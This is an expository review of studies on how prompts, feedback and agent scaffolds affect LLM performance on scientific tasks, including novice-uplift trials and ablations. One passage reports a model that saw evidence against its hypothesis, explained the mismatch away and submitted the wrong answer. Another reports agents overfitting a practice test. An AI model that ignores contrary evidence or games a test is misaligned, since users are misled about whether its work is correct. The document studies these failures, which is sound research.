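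Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) tested a small change in wording in *Prompt Engineering is Complicated and Contingent*, the first of the Prompting Science Reports from the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School. They asked GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini each question in GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, 100 times under each prompt. One prompt began "Please answer the following question" and another "I order you to answer the following question". On single questions, the choice between them changed GPT-4o's accuracy by up to 60 percentage points. "Please" worked better on some questions and the order on others, and the differences cancelled out across the whole set.

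Ordinary sampling error cannot explain a 60-point gap, since with 100 independent trials of each prompt the standard error of the gap is at most 7 points. A likelier explanation is that the team ran the models at a temperature of zero, where the program always takes the token that the model rates most probable. If two answers are nearly tied, a trivial change of wording can reverse their order, and then most of the 100 replies change together. In such a case, politeness changes the answer without drawing out more of the model's knowledge. A scientist cannot make use of this effect because nobody can tell beforehand which answer it will favor on a new question.

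The instruction about how to format the answer did help consistently, and scores fell when the team removed it. As in the auditing game, some apparent lack of ability may only be uncertainty about the expected answer format.

Scores also depended heavily on how often a model had to answer a question correctly. The models did best when a question counted as solved if more than half of the 100 replies were correct. When all 100 had to be correct, most conditions barely beat random guessing. A model that answers a question correctly 95 times in 100 still fails this strict standard. The strict standard suits a chemist who asks once and acts on the answer, but not a search in which a reliable checker can reject wrong answers.

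Meincke and colleagues concluded that the choice of model matters more overall than these prompt variations. Their system prompt called the model "a very intelligent assistant" in every condition, so the experiment did not test whether such labels help. Telling a model that it is an expert may make it less accurate. An article in Search Engine Journal, a trade publication, describes research in which the models trained most heavily to follow instructions gained the most in tone and safety from such personas but also lost the most factual accuracy. The article recommends neutral prompts for statistics and technical explanations. Although this account is second-hand, it is a reason to test a persona before relying on it.

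### Putting chemistry into the prompt

Scientists more often add subject knowledge to a prompt than polite wording. Liu, Luo and colleagues (2024) tested this approach on GPT-3.5 in *Integrating Chemistry Knowledge in Large Language Models via Prompt Engineering*, using 1,280 questions about 40 small molecules, 40 enzymes and 40 crystals. They compared a plain question with four other prompts. One contained sample questions and answers, one assigned the model the role of an expert, and one added "Let's think step by step", then the usual way to make a model write out its reasoning. The fourth, their own design, contained worked examples that followed a chemist's or biologist's reasoning.

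The prompt design did best on nearly all the questions about molecules and crystals and on more than half of those about enzymes, and in the best cases it more than doubled the score. It helped most when the model could reach the answer by following a procedure and the prompt supplied several relevant properties. For example, to judge whether a molecule could work as a drug, the model could check its weight and bonding against Lipinski's rule of five, a standard rule of thumb. The prompt gave little or no advantage on molecular weight or the number of amino acids in an enzyme, because an example of good reasoning doesn't supply the reliable arithmetic needed for the first or the remembered fact needed for the second.

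GPT-3.5's accuracy on enzymes rose with the number of reviewed publications about each one, and its accuracy on crystals with more than ten atoms in the formula was generally below 15%. Prompts helped the model use its training data, but they could not make up for a shortage of publications, which is always a problem in research on new compounds.

It is unclear how much of the gain came from the chemistry, because the design also had several simulated experts answer each question and took the majority answer. Voting alone can raise accuracy. If three independent answers are each right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 65% of the time. A fair comparison would have given every prompt the same number of votes. The result is also old, and current reasoning models work through a problem step by step without being asked, so the gap between the plain question and the other prompts might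 be much smaller today.

### Feedback with and without new information

All the chemistry prompts were one-shot, meaning the model received the text and answered. With iterative prompting, the result depends heavily on the feedback the model receives about its last attempt. Feedback can give away the answer. On a question with four options, three replies of "wrong" leave only the right one, even for a model without any scientific knowledge. If the user says "try again" whatever the model answered, the reply gives no information about the answer, although the model gets another chance to reason. A chemist's steering prompt or a mathematician's hint can contain far more information than either kind of feedback.

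Diefenbacher and colleagues tested very informative feedback by letting the agent submit its scores at any time and receive its SIC, two other measures of accuracy and two graphs, all calculated from the true labels. The agents made an average of 50 or more calls to the model, compared with 35 to 40 without feedback, but their average SIC was about the same. The researchers had also changed the prompt to state that there was new physics in the data, rather than that there might be, so even a clear gain could have come from either change.

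In the best single run with feedback, the agent tried an isolation forest and then an autoencoder, a neural network that looks for unusual data, but neither improved its SIC. It switched to another kind of neural network and reached a SIC of over 12. It then plotted the highest-scoring collisions, saw a bump, and reported a mass of 3.47, with the wrong unit, and a signal share of 0.53%. The true values were 3.5 and 0.6%. Nobody has the true labels in a real search, so researchers can give this kind of feedback only while developing a method on simulated data.

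That run used a prompt that also set a target, a SIC of at least 20, but the target hurt other runs. The prompts never explained what SIC meant. Under each prompt that included the target, between five and seven of the 16 runs failed. One agent passed 15, which specialists would consider high, but kept trying to reach 20 until it had used up its calls, so the run counted as a failure. The averages exclude failed runs, including this one, even though it scored better than the celebrated success.

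A run without feedback shows the opposite problem. When the agents had to search the full range of masses, one of them produced scores with a SIC of about 30, far above any other run in that test. But it had no way to tell that its scores separated the signal well. It noticed that most of them were close to 0.5, declared that there was no new physics and stopped.

A model can also write its own feedback, which adds no outside facts. In *MOOSE-Chem*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025) built a system that does this for chemical hypotheses. They tested it on 51 chemistry and materials papers published in 2024, after GPT-4o's training data ended. Chemistry PhD students split each paper into a research question, a survey of existing methods, the earlier papers that had inspired the work, and the hypothesis, which the system had to reconstruct. Scores ran from 0 to 5 according to how many of the original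 hypothesis's key points the model recovered and used in the same way.

When the prompts supplied the right inspiring papers, GPT-4o gave the best hypothesis for each question an average score of 4.1 with the survey and 3.9 without it. Human experts marked more strictly, giving the best hypotheses written with the survey an average of 3.4. The experts' average fell to 2.1 in a harder test, where the system had to pick the inspiring papers out of a collection of 300. That test also used questions and surveys with fewer clues, so the comparison is rough, but supplying the right papers seems to have helped much more than supplying the survey.

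For each pairing of a question with an inspiring paper, MOOSE-Chem writes several different hypotheses, criticises and revises each one, then combines them. In a version that looked for inspiration only once, removing this procedure lowered the best score per question from 3.77 to 2.86, but the average score only from 2.73 to 2.58. An older system that revised its hypotheses without first producing variants had a best score of 2.88. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from making more varied attempts and keeping the best, rather than from the model's criticism of its own work.

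Picking out the best hypotheses required the published one as a guide, which a working chemist would not have. A chemist who relied on GPT-4o's own ratings instead would have done little better than one who picked at random. On average, the hypotheses with full marks ranked 49% of the way down GPT-4o's list, and those that used none of the right papers ranked 50% of the way down.

### When a novice writes the prompt

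Researchers who knew the subject wrote the prompts in all these experiments. Most people who use a model know less about the problem, and may not know what to ask or when to doubt the reply. Randomized trials can measure how much this matters. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports one on medical advice, and *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports one in which people worked in a teaching-style laboratory without an instructor.

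The 153 participants in the laboratory trial had little or no lab experience. They attempted biology tasks for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. About half could use only the internet, and the rest could also use the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI.

Four of the 77 people with models completed the core sequence of tasks, against five of the 76 without. These rates were far below the 40% and 19% or so that Hong and colleagues had planned for, so the trial was too small to detect a moderate benefit. When they pooled the results from all the tasks, they estimated that models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. People with models also tended to get further through the steps of a task, even when they did not finish it.

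Some of the shortfall may have occurred because participants didn't prompt the models well. They had four hours of training in using models, and 40% of those with access never uploaded an image, although much of the work involved judging things by eye. But on the one task where the team checked, people who used the models more did no better. The models also often gave wrong answers on some tasks, and better questions might not have fixed this. The trial did not include experts using the same models on the same tasks, so it cannot distinguish knowledge that novices failed to draw out from knowledge that the models lacked.

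*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that access to models raised novices' accuracy on computer-based biology questions from about 5% to over 17%. Accuracy therefore rose about three and a half times; the paper's figure of 4.16 times is an odds ratio. On many of the tests, novices with a model scored close to the model alone or above it, so they lost little of the model's accuracy.

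The form of the task may account for much of the contrast. Hong and colleagues point out that experts write benchmark questions, in technical language. A novice who pastes such a question into a model is using an expert's prompt, while a novice at a laboratory bench has to notice the problem and describe it first. A model's benchmark score therefore partly reflects the question writer's expertise. The models in the laboratory trial are now more than a year old, and newer ones may be better at asking a novice for missing details.

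## Changing the scaffold while the model stays the same

In a scaffold experiment, researchers give the same model the same tasks and change the program around the model. Two 2026 studies did this with several models, and their results seem to conflict. In one, the choice of scaffold accounted for only 1.5% of the explained variance in success at scientific tasks, while in the other it changed a single model's accuracy by as much as 28 percentage points.

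### Two simple scaffolds in eight scientific domains

The 1.5% comes from Ríos-García and colleagues, who ran more than 25,000 trials with Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4o and GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI. They tested each model with both ReAct and structured tool calling. Some tasks had a known route to the answer, such as building a catalyst surface for a simulation or operating an atomic force microscope. Others required the model to form and test hypotheses to identify a molecule from its spectra, find out which metal ions were in a solution, or work out the layout of a hidden network of resistors.

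To find out what drove success, the team first tested each model's knowledge and reasoning in each domain with separate questions. Item response theory, a method from educational testing, turned the answers into ability scores. It takes the probability that model *j* answers question *i* correctly to be

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−*aᵢ*(*θⱼ* − *bᵢ*))),

where *θⱼ* is the model's ability, *bᵢ* is the question's difficulty, and *aᵢ* is how sharply the question separates stronger models from weaker ones. A second equation then predicted how often runs would succeed from these abilities, the domain, the breadth of the task, the scaffold and the length of the tool descriptions. Reasoning ability accounted for 41.4% of the explained variance, domain and breadth for 30.1%, the scaffold for 1.5% and the tool descriptions for 0.1%.

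With only three models, "reasoning ability" could mean almost any difference between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the other two, including newer training or tidier output. The 41.4% is safer to read as a rough measure of how much the choice of model mattered.

A more serious limitation of the scaffold figure is that the equation gives the scaffold the same effect on every model. None of the eight versions the team compared had a term for how well a particular model suits a particular scaffold. Yet average scores across all 17 combinations of domain and task breadth show that the models responded very differently.

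| Model | ReAct | Structured tool calling |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 53% | 49% |
| GPT-4o | 22% | 20% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 4% | 32% |

In the study best known for finding that scaffolds hardly matter, a change of scaffold raised GPT-OSS-120B's score by 28 points. On building catalyst surfaces, the model scored 0% in ReAct and 100% with tool calling. Formatting is the most likely reason. Malformed output, such as a missing closing tag or invalid tool arguments, affected 41% of its traces and 0.5% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's. The team deliberately did not repair these errors, so that every model had the same minimal scaffold. Anyone who had tested GPT-OSS-120B only in ReAct would have wrongly concluded that it couldn't build catalyst surfaces.

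Claude Sonnet 4.5's averages were similar with ReAct and tool calling, but its scores on some tasks differed widely. It did better with ReAct on the simpler spectroscopy tasks (42% against 25%) and on medium-difficulty ion identification (46% against 22%), but better with tool calling on guided molecular simulations (80% against 53%). Differences in opposite directions largely cancel out in an average. Some of them may also be due to chance, since the team ran only five trials per task.

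### Evidence that the models ignored

Ríos-García and colleagues also looked at how the models reasoned. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 label the steps in a sample of traces, using categories such as hypothesis, test, evidence and judgement, and link each step to the ones it drew on. In 68% of traces, the model obtained a result and carried on without using it. In 53%, it stated a hypothesis that it never tested. It revised a belief in response to contrary evidence in only 26%, and used several independent tests to check one hypothesis in 7%.

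In one spectroscopy run, Claude Sonnet 4.5 proposed an isopropyl ester and simulated its spectrum, which showed a signal from six hydrogen atoms where the measured spectrum showed three. The model wrote "So this isn't isopropyl ester", then attributed the mismatch to errors in the simulation and submitted the isopropyl ester as its answer.

The exact rates are uncertain. An appendix gives 88% for ignored evidence in both Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o, and puts belief revision at 4% and 1%. The percentages also count traces in which a pattern occurs, so a long run that overlooked one reading may count the same as a run that overlooked everything. The labels seem sound, though, since human experts agreed with 95.7% of them in a check of 25 traces.

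The team concluded from these results that scaffold engineering alone cannot repair the models' reasoning, which goes further than the evidence. The labelled traces all came from ReAct, because only ReAct makes the reasoning explicit, so they cannot show whether another scaffold would have changed it. Two experts did annotate traces from both scaffolds by hand, and some behaviour differed a lot between the two. They marked 139 hallucinations by GPT-4o in ReAct and 28 with tool calling. Claude Sonnet 4.5 made 240 planning statements in ReAct and 34 with tool calling. The differences are too large to dismiss, even though these are raw counts.

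Neither scaffold had anything designed to catch the mistake with the ester. A few lines of code could compare the number of hydrogens in the simulated and measured signals and block the submission until the two numbers matched. The model might then have found the right molecule or run out of steps, but it could not have submitted this wrong one. In long runs, the scaffold may have caused some of the neglect. When the history exceeded the model's input limit, the scaffold cut earlier tool outputs to 100 characters, which would remove most of a spectrum. The paper's limitations section says that its scores measure performance with minimal scaffolds, without planners, summaries, retrieval or teams of agents.

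### Starting from another run's work

In a further experiment, Ríos-García and colleagues gave the model part of an earlier run, either successful or failed, as if it were its own history. They chose tasks that a model had solved in 20% to 80% of previous trials. Each new run began with either the first one or two steps of an old run or all but its last one or two steps. The program repeated the old tool calls so that the observations were real, and the model continued from there.

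On a workflow task, which was to train a program to predict the properties of materials, giving the model just one or two steps from a successful run raised its success rate. Steps from failed runs did little harm. On spectroscopy and ion identification, the success rate rose only when the model received nearly all of a successful run, and giving it nearly all of a failed run cut the success rate to 12% or less.

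The team calls this an extreme form of scaffolding and takes the weak effect of the early steps as further evidence that the limit lies in the model. A simpler explanation is that the first steps of a successful run may contain almost nothing that the model would not have done anyway. A spectroscopy run, for example, is likely to begin with requests for spectra, which failed runs also contain. A nearly complete successful run, by contrast, may already contain the answer, in which case finishing it takes little scientific ability.

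In the failed runs, the model rarely recovered once its history contained a wrong line of reasoning, even though it could often solve the same tasks from a fresh start. This is a reason to restart a doubtful run with an empty history, which neither scaffold did. To do so, a scaffold needs a way to detect that a run is going wrong.

### Three scaffolds on a test of general assistance

The 28-point gap comes from *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026). GAIA tests general assistance, with questions that require web searches, file reading and several steps of reasoning. It isn't a science test, but like reviewing a scientific literature, it involves finding and combining scattered facts. Starace, an independent researcher, used five models and three scaffolds on 53 easier and 86 harder questions, with three attempts at each question.

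One scaffold was ReAct. In another, planner-actor-rater, the planner suggests steps, the actor carries them out with tools, and the rater reviews the answer and can send it back. The last, planner-then-executor, has the model write a complete plan without tools and then gives the plan to a fresh copy of the model to carry out. The same model filled every role, so any improvement came from how the work was organised.

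The table shows percentage accuracy on the harder questions. It excludes runs that ended because of a software fault, which affected only Anthropic's models.

| Model | ReAct | Planner-actor-rater | Planner-then-executor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31.4 | 50.7 | 24.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.3 | 74.4 | 71.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.8 | 83.7 | 82.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 69.4 | 75.2 | 86.0 |
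| GPT-5.5 | 76.4 | 77.9 | 82.2 |

Claude Opus 4.7 trailed GPT-5.5 by 21 points in the ReAct scaffold and led it by 6 in the planner-actor-rater scaffold. Someone who tested both models in only one of these scaffolds would have been confident about which was better, but would have reached the opposite conclusion with the other.

On the harder questions, ReAct also made the most tool calls, averaging 22 per attempt, compared with 9 for planner-actor-rater and 6 for planner-then-executor. When a tool returned an error partway through, ReAct reached a correct answer 38% of the time, compared with 57% for planner-actor-rater and 51% for planner-then-executor. The rater may catch mistakes that a single loop would carry forward, and a written plan may remain usable after one failed step, but Starace did not test either explanation.

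Before collecting data, Starace had publicly registered a prediction that stronger models would depend less on the scaffold. On the easier questions, Anthropic's models behaved as predicted. The gap between the best and worst scaffold was 25 points for Haiku (the smallest model), 13 for Sonnet and 3 for Opus (the largest). On the harder questions the gaps were 26, 22 and 28, and Starace rejected the prediction.

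However, the scaffolds did not have the same tools. ReAct had a web browser, while the other two had a search tool and a text editor, so comparisons with ReAct mix the effects of the loop and the tools. Starace acknowledges this and names planner-actor-rater against planner-then-executor as the clean comparison. On the harder questions, the gap between those two scaffolds is about 26 points for Haiku, 3 for Sonnet and 1 for Opus. With equal tools, the rejected prediction seems to hold for Anthropic's models. It holds less well across companies, since the gap is 11 points for Gemini and 4 for GPT-5.5.

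The results are also uncertain because 348 of the 6,255 planned runs, all with Anthropic's models, did not finish. Most ended when Anthropic's service returned an error code that the software could not read, typically after the scaffold had dropped earlier web addresses from a long history. Questions that produce long histories are probably harder than average, so leaving these runs out may inflate the scores of the two scaffolds in which they occurred. If every unfinished run counts as wrong, the gap for Opus falls from 28 points to 14.

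Starace also departed from the registered plan by switching off the models' built-in reasoning, because its cost had been unpredictable in trial runs. A scaffold that forces a model to plan may only replace planning the model would otherwise do by itself, so the gaps might be much smaller in normal use, with reasoning switched on.

Random error alone can produce a small gap between the best and worst scores, because that difference can never be negative. If three scaffolds were equally good and each accuracy had an independent random error of 3 points, the gap would still average about 5 points. GPT-5.5's 6-point gap is therefore weak evidence that the scaffold affected its accuracy.

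### How 1.5% and 28 points can both be right

A factor's share of the variance depends on what else varies in the experiment. Suppose model A scores 20 and 22 in two scaffolds, and model B scores 60 and 62. The models' averages, 21 and 61, are each 20 points from the overall mean of 41, which gives a variance of 20² = 400. The scaffolds' averages, 40 and 42, are each 1 point from that mean, which gives a variance of 1. The scaffold therefore accounts for 1/401 of the total, or about 0.25%.

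If A instead scores 46 and 74, and B scores 48 and 76, the models' averages are 1 point from the overall mean and the scaffolds' averages are 14 points from it. The scaffold then accounts for 196/197 of the variance, or 99.5%. A small share for the scaffold can mean that the scaffolds were nearly alike or that the models were very different, and both were partly true in the study by Ríos-García and colleagues. Their two scaffolds run the same loop and differ mainly in how the model writes a command. Their models ranged from GPT-4o (August 2024 version) to Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025).

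In the same calculation on the 15 accuracies in Starace's table, the model accounts for 74% of the variance, the scaffold for 13%, and how well particular models suit particular scaffolds for the other 13%. Removing Claude Haiku 4.5, by far the weakest of the five models, changes these shares to 24%, 54% and 22%, which makes the scaffold the largest factor instead of the model.

For the six averages from Ríos-García and colleagues, the calculation attributes 77% to the model, 5% to the scaffold and 18% to the match between the two. The scaffold and the match together account for 23% there and 26% in Starace's full table. The comparison is rough because it ignores random error and uses averages over tasks, whereas the published 1.5% comes from an equation that also accounts for differences in difficulty between tasks. Even so, the two studies' results differ much less than their headlines.

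A scientist who already has a model needs to know how many more problems it would solve in a different scaffold, which the share of variance doesn't measure. For GPT-OSS-120B and Claude Opus 4.7, that number could be large.

### Scaffolds that do more

The scaffolds in both studies were simple, but a more elaborate one can supply knowledge that the model lacks or fails to use. In *ReCreate*, Hao, Wang and colleagues (2026) used one AI model to write scaffolds for another. GPT-5-mini attempted about 20 practice tasks in a subject such as data analysis. Claude Opus 4.5 then read the traces and test results, worked out why attempts had failed, and rewrote the instructions, tools and stored notes. Finally, GPT-5-mini used the new scaffold on tasks outside the practice set.

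The team compared nine methods, all with GPT-5-mini doing the tasks. ReCreate had the highest average score, 66.2%, over 13 sets of problems in software, data science, mathematics and everyday digital tasks. The other eight methods averaged between 55.6% and 60.6%. Some of ReCreate's leads amount to only a few problems. On counting and probability, it scored 100% while several others scored 94.7%, a difference of two problems out of 38.

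Some of the changes drew out abilities that GPT-5-mini already had. For example, it could hold back data for testing a statistical model, but it often reported accuracy on the data it had used for fitting. One added rule instructed it to test on separate data. In software tasks, it sometimes submitted an empty answer because it had saved its changes too early. Adding a check before submission raised the success rate by more than 2%.

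Other improvements probably came from Claude Opus 4.5. When GPT-5-mini wrote the scaffolds itself, they failed to beat the human-designed ones in most subjects. Opus may have been better at finding the causes of failure, or it may have written some of its own knowledge into the instructions. In either case, GPT-5-mini's results on the tasks partly reflected Opus's ability. A laboratory that reports what a small model achieved in a sophisticated scaffold should also say who or what wrote the scaffold.

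Different scaffolds often solve different problems. Counting every problem that at least one of them solved always favours the collection over any single scaffold, partly because the collection gets more attempts. If a model always solves 50 out of 100 problems, solves another 20 half the time and never solves the other 30, a single run solves 60 on average. Nine runs in the same scaffold will together solve almost 70. So nine different scaffolds show a benefit from variety only if together they solve more than nine runs of the best one.

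More work does not automatically lead to better results either. *Grow a Research World for AI-Scientists* (Lu, Konan and Liu, 2026) turns 1,000 machine-learning papers into tasks in which an AI model tries to beat each paper's method. On ten of these tasks, neither the computing time nor the number of turns a run used explained more than 2% of the variance in scores. However, all the models had the same computing budget and chose how much of it to use. They may work longest on the problems they find hardest, which would hide any benefit from the extra work. To measure that benefit, researchers would have to set the number of turns themselves.

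Lu and colleagues varied what the models started with. Models beat the paper's method in 84% of attempts when they received working code for it, and in 74% when they received only the problem. The ranking of the models also changed, and some did much better with existing code than without it. A model's place on a leaderboard can therefore depend on how much existing work it is given.

### Which scaffold a fair test should use

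Evaluators cannot try every scaffold, so many call their scores lower bounds. METR, a research organisation, does this in its main paper measuring how long a task AI models can complete. The paper warns that proper elicitation can make a very large difference. According to Starace's summary, METR spent two to three engineer-weeks tuning scaffolds for two of the models it tested and put less effort into the rest.

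Lower bounds are hard to compare. If model A can score at least 60 and model B at least 50, B may still be the better model. The problem is worse when one of them has had weeks of tuning. It also affects trends over time, because if evaluators work harder on each new model, some of the apparent progress will come from their extra effort.

The missing performance can be large. Starace cites a study by Pimpale and colleagues in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 33% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs, under low elicitation and 62.2% under high elicitation. Starace also cites an audit of 4,766 papers by Gringras and Salahshoor, which found that the typical paper's results were 10.85 points behind the frontier at the time of testing on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines many benchmarks. The audit measures how far published claims lag behind the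 best available conditions, rather than how much one model would gain from a better scaffold, so the two figures should not be added.

Zhu and colleagues recommend comparing models in the same scaffold, with the same memory, tools and rules for handling errors. They liken this to comparing engines on a test bench. Testing each model in its developer's own scaffold is more like comparing lap times, which also depend on the car, the driver and the tyres. Both measurements are useful, and Zhu and colleagues would publish a separate ranking for each.

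Even a shared scaffold requires some choices. Zhu and colleagues point out that one definition of a tool may not work for every provider. OpenAI's strict mode requires every field to be marked as required, while Gemini accepts only part of the standard format for describing tools. The tester has to translate the definition, and a poor translation can make the model look weak. The scaffold also needs a parser to turn text into commands, and a lenient parser may repair a misplaced bracket that a strict one would record as a failure.

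A shared scaffold can therefore unintentionally favour some models. Ríos-García and colleagues tested all three models in their study with ReAct, whose format suited GPT-OSS-120B so badly that it scored 4%. The comparison was a fair measure of how the models perform in ReAct, but it was close to useless for measuring what GPT-OSS-120B knows about chemistry and materials.

Using each model's best scaffold avoids that problem but requires equal effort for every model, which is hard to define and takes a lot of work. It can also inflate the results, because if a tester tries ten scaffolds on the same questions and reports the highest score, some of that score will be luck. Hao and colleagues avoided this by developing their scaffolds on one set of tasks and testing them on another.

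A better design is to run every model in every scaffold and publish the whole table, as both large studies did. Readers can then compare models within a column, or look along a row to see how much a model's results depend on its scaffold. Where a full table would cost too much, Starace suggests running at least one alternative scaffold. With a second scaffold, GPT-OSS-120B's average rose from 4% to 32%.

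## Removing parts of the scaffold to see which ones matter

When one scaffold beats another, the scores do not show which part made the difference. To find out, researchers run an ablation, in which they remove one part, run the system again and compare the results. This measures what the part adds when all the other parts are in place, which can differ a lot from what it adds in a different setup.

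### Where ablations mislead

Removing one part at a time can hide its value if another part does the same job. *Auto-Configuring Scientific Simulators with Lightweight Coding-Agent Adapters* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes an add-on that helps the coding agent Claude Code write input files for scientific simulators. The add-on includes a checking program that the agent can run at any time, and a gate that runs the same check each time the agent tries to finish. Suppose 30% of first drafts contain an error that this check reveals. Without the gate, the agent may still find the errors by running the program, and without the program, the gate will find them. Each part therefore looks useless when it is removed alone, but removing both could leave errors in 30% of the finished files.

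Other parts work only in combination. If adding both a literature search and an instruction to use its results raises success from 20% to 50%, and neither helps alone, then removing either one lowers success by 30 percentage points. Adding the two losses gives 60 points, twice what the pair contributes.

Testing every combination reveals both problems, but four parts require 16 versions and ten require 1,024. Ming Liu of Amazon tested all 32 combinations of planning instructions, tools, working memory, a step-by-step reasoning format and self-criticism in *More Is Not Always Better* (2026). On school mathematics, the small model Llama-3.1-8B got 24% right with all five parts and 42% without the planning instructions. On questions that require combining several articles, adding self-criticism to tools lowered the small model's score from 0.284 to 0.212 but raised the score of a 70-billion-parameter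 version from 0.369 to 0.441. Extra parts made almost no difference with Claude Haiku 4.5. An ablation result may therefore not carry over to another model.

Removing a part also shortens the prompt. If the score rises, the part may have contained bad advice, or the model may just work better with a shorter prompt. Ming Liu ran a control with prompts of matched length and concluded that length did not explain the losses.

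### The scientific method as a scaffold

In *The Little Scientist*, Smith (2026), an independent researcher, used ablation to test whether an AI agent benefits from following the scientific method. The scaffold was built around GLM-4.7, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and the agent's task was to write algorithms that find DNA motifs, the short patterns where transcription factors (proteins that help switch genes on and off) attach. In each round, the agent stated a hypothesis, predicted its next score, changed the code, tested it and reconciled the result with the prediction. It also kept a notebook, called the "causal model", of what it had tried and what the results meant. When progress stalled, a second agent proposed a new way of looking at the problem.

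The scaffold produced an algorithm called DALE. Smith measured it by AUROC, the probability that a sequence the protein binds scores higher than one it doesn't bind, so random guessing gives 0.5. Across 132 transcription factors, DALE averaged 0.842 and the standard tool, STREME, averaged 0.803. DALE also ran 11 times faster. On this result alone, the scientific method seemed to work.

Smith registered the ablation plan on 22 August 2026, before the first run, and later added versions of the scaffold through dated amendments. Ten agents ran each version for 15 scored rounds. The main measure was each agent's best score in those rounds on a practice test of 15 transcription factors. This score seems to combine AUROC with a bonus for speed, since one run scored above 1.

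As a control, Smith collected 202 single attempts by fresh agents that received no feedback. The best of 15 such attempts scores about 0.846 on average, and finding it takes as many evaluations as a 15-round run.

| Version | Average best score in 15 rounds |
|---|---|
| Minimal prompt: the problem, the test interface, a starting algorithm and the last attempt | 0.890 |
| Full scaffold without reconciliation | 0.854 |
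| No scientific method, but with record-keeping | 0.850 |
| Full scaffold without the causal model | 0.849 |
| No scientific method | 0.846 |
| *Control: best of 15 single attempts* | *0.846* |
| Full scaffold without predictions | 0.843 |
| Full scaffold, with one overall score as feedback | 0.832 |
| No scientific method, with one overall score as feedback | 0.811 |
| Full scaffold with a compulsory worksheet | 0.807 |
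| Full scaffold | 0.794 |

Smith concluded that most of the scaffold was not worthwhile. Seven of the ten versions failed to beat single attempts made with the prompt from the "no scientific method" version. The full scaffold did worse than single attempts and used about 111 million tokens per run, compared with 15 million for 15 single attempts and 7 million for the minimal prompt. Most of those tokens came from the agent rereading its own accumulated text. In the versions that required predictions, the actual score fell inside the agent's predicted range only 32% to 61% of the time, and the predictions did not improve with practice.

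The evidence that the full scaffold lowers scores is weaker than Smith implies by calling them "decisively" below the control. Smith's test accounts for the spread among single attempts but not among the full scaffold's own runs. Those ten runs had a standard deviation of 0.082, so their average has a standard error of 0.026. That puts the average two standard errors below the control, a gap that could still be due to chance.

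No single part stands out as harmful either. Removing one part of the full scaffold raised the score by 0.04 to 0.06, but by Smith's calculation, ten runs per version can reliably detect only differences of 0.063 or more. All these comparisons also share the same ten full-scaffold runs, so if those runs scored low by chance, every removal would look like an improvement. The four gains add up to 0.20, but removing the whole scientific method raised the score by only 0.05. The registered plan assumed that removals could not raise the score, so Smith rightly labels the improvement as exploratory.

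The evidence for the minimal prompt is stronger. All ten of its runs matched or beat the control's average, which would be very unlikely if it were no better than single attempts. But Smith never collected single attempts made with the minimal prompt. The prompt's advantage might come from showing the model its last attempt to improve on, or from including so little else. None of the versions padded a short prompt with filler to separate these explanations.

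Even this advantage disappeared on a harder test, which used 53 transcription factors and ordinary human DNA for comparison. The best algorithm from the full scaffold scored 0.877, the best single attempt 0.876 and the best from the minimal prompt 0.874. Some agents had overfit the practice test. In one run, an early algorithm scored 0.816 on the harder test, a middle one 0.844 and a late one 0.699, although the practice score had kept rising. So the study gives good evidence that the scientific-method scaffold wasted tokens, but little evidence that it led to worse algorithms.

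Of the system's parts, detailed feedback has the strongest evidence of having helped. Among agents working without the scientific method, those that saw results for each transcription factor did better than those that saw only one overall score. The difference was 0.038 (95% interval 0.006 to 0.081) over whole runs, some of which went past 15 rounds. In the full scaffold, agents with only the overall score did slightly better. The long notes may have distracted agents from the extra information, or the difference may be chance. An appendix also describes the "no scientific method" agents as having received a single score. If that is correct, the comparison between those agents could not have measured the effect of detailed feedback.

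An episode before the ablation also suggests that feedback matters. The original search went 49 runs without an accepted improvement while a fault deleted the detailed results before the agent could read them. Progress resumed after Smith fixed the fault, but Smith had also replaced the test data and rewritten the prompt.

Smith draws a much broader conclusion, that AI agents "do not reason their way past what training placed in the weights". Motif discovery is a favourable case for that view because researchers have worked on it for three decades, and DALE builds on two established techniques, counting short DNA words and refining the best ones statistically. Results from one model on one such problem cannot show that agents never reason their way to something new.

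### From a list of ideas to a required procedure

Kang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Generalist Agents Automate Data Curation?*, added guidance to a simple setup instead of removing it from a complex one. Their agents had to choose 10,000 training examples from a pool of 665,000 for LLaVA-1.5-7B, a model that answers questions about images. A fixed program trained the model on each selection and returned its average score on eight tests. The model scored 28.8 without this training, 37.1 when trained on the whole pool, and an average of 31.9 when trained on random selections of 10,000.

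Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.7, worked under five conditions, with ten rounds per session. The open prompt explained only the task and the tools. Two light scaffolds added optional help. One gave a list of strategies, and the other gave cards summarising methods from research papers. Two heavy scaffolds imposed a procedure. In "self-research", the agent had to write an observation based on concrete evidence, a hypothesis and an expected effect before each change. In "adapt papers", it had to choose a published method from the cards, explain why it applied and turn it into working code.

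The team used Claude Opus 4.7 to label every round. The middle columns show the percentage of rounds in which the agent tried a new type of strategy, based its choice on concrete evidence, or made a shallow adjustment.

| Scaffold | New strategy | Evidence | Shallow | Average best score | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open prompt | 27 | 57 | 47 | 33.7 | 32.5–34.0 |
| List of strategies | 43 | 51 | 46 | 33.8 | 33.7–34.0 |
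| Optional paper cards | 38 | 70 | 37 | 33.6 | 33.4–33.7 |
| Self-research | 34 | 91 | 9 | 32.9 | 32.5–33.3 |
| Adapt papers | 67 | 100 | 0 | 34.0 | 32.6–34.9 |

The light scaffolds did not improve the best scores. They mostly changed the agent's written plans, which mentioned richer strategies, such as choosing examples by their difficulty for the model, but the code usually adjusted how many examples came from each source or filtered answers by length.

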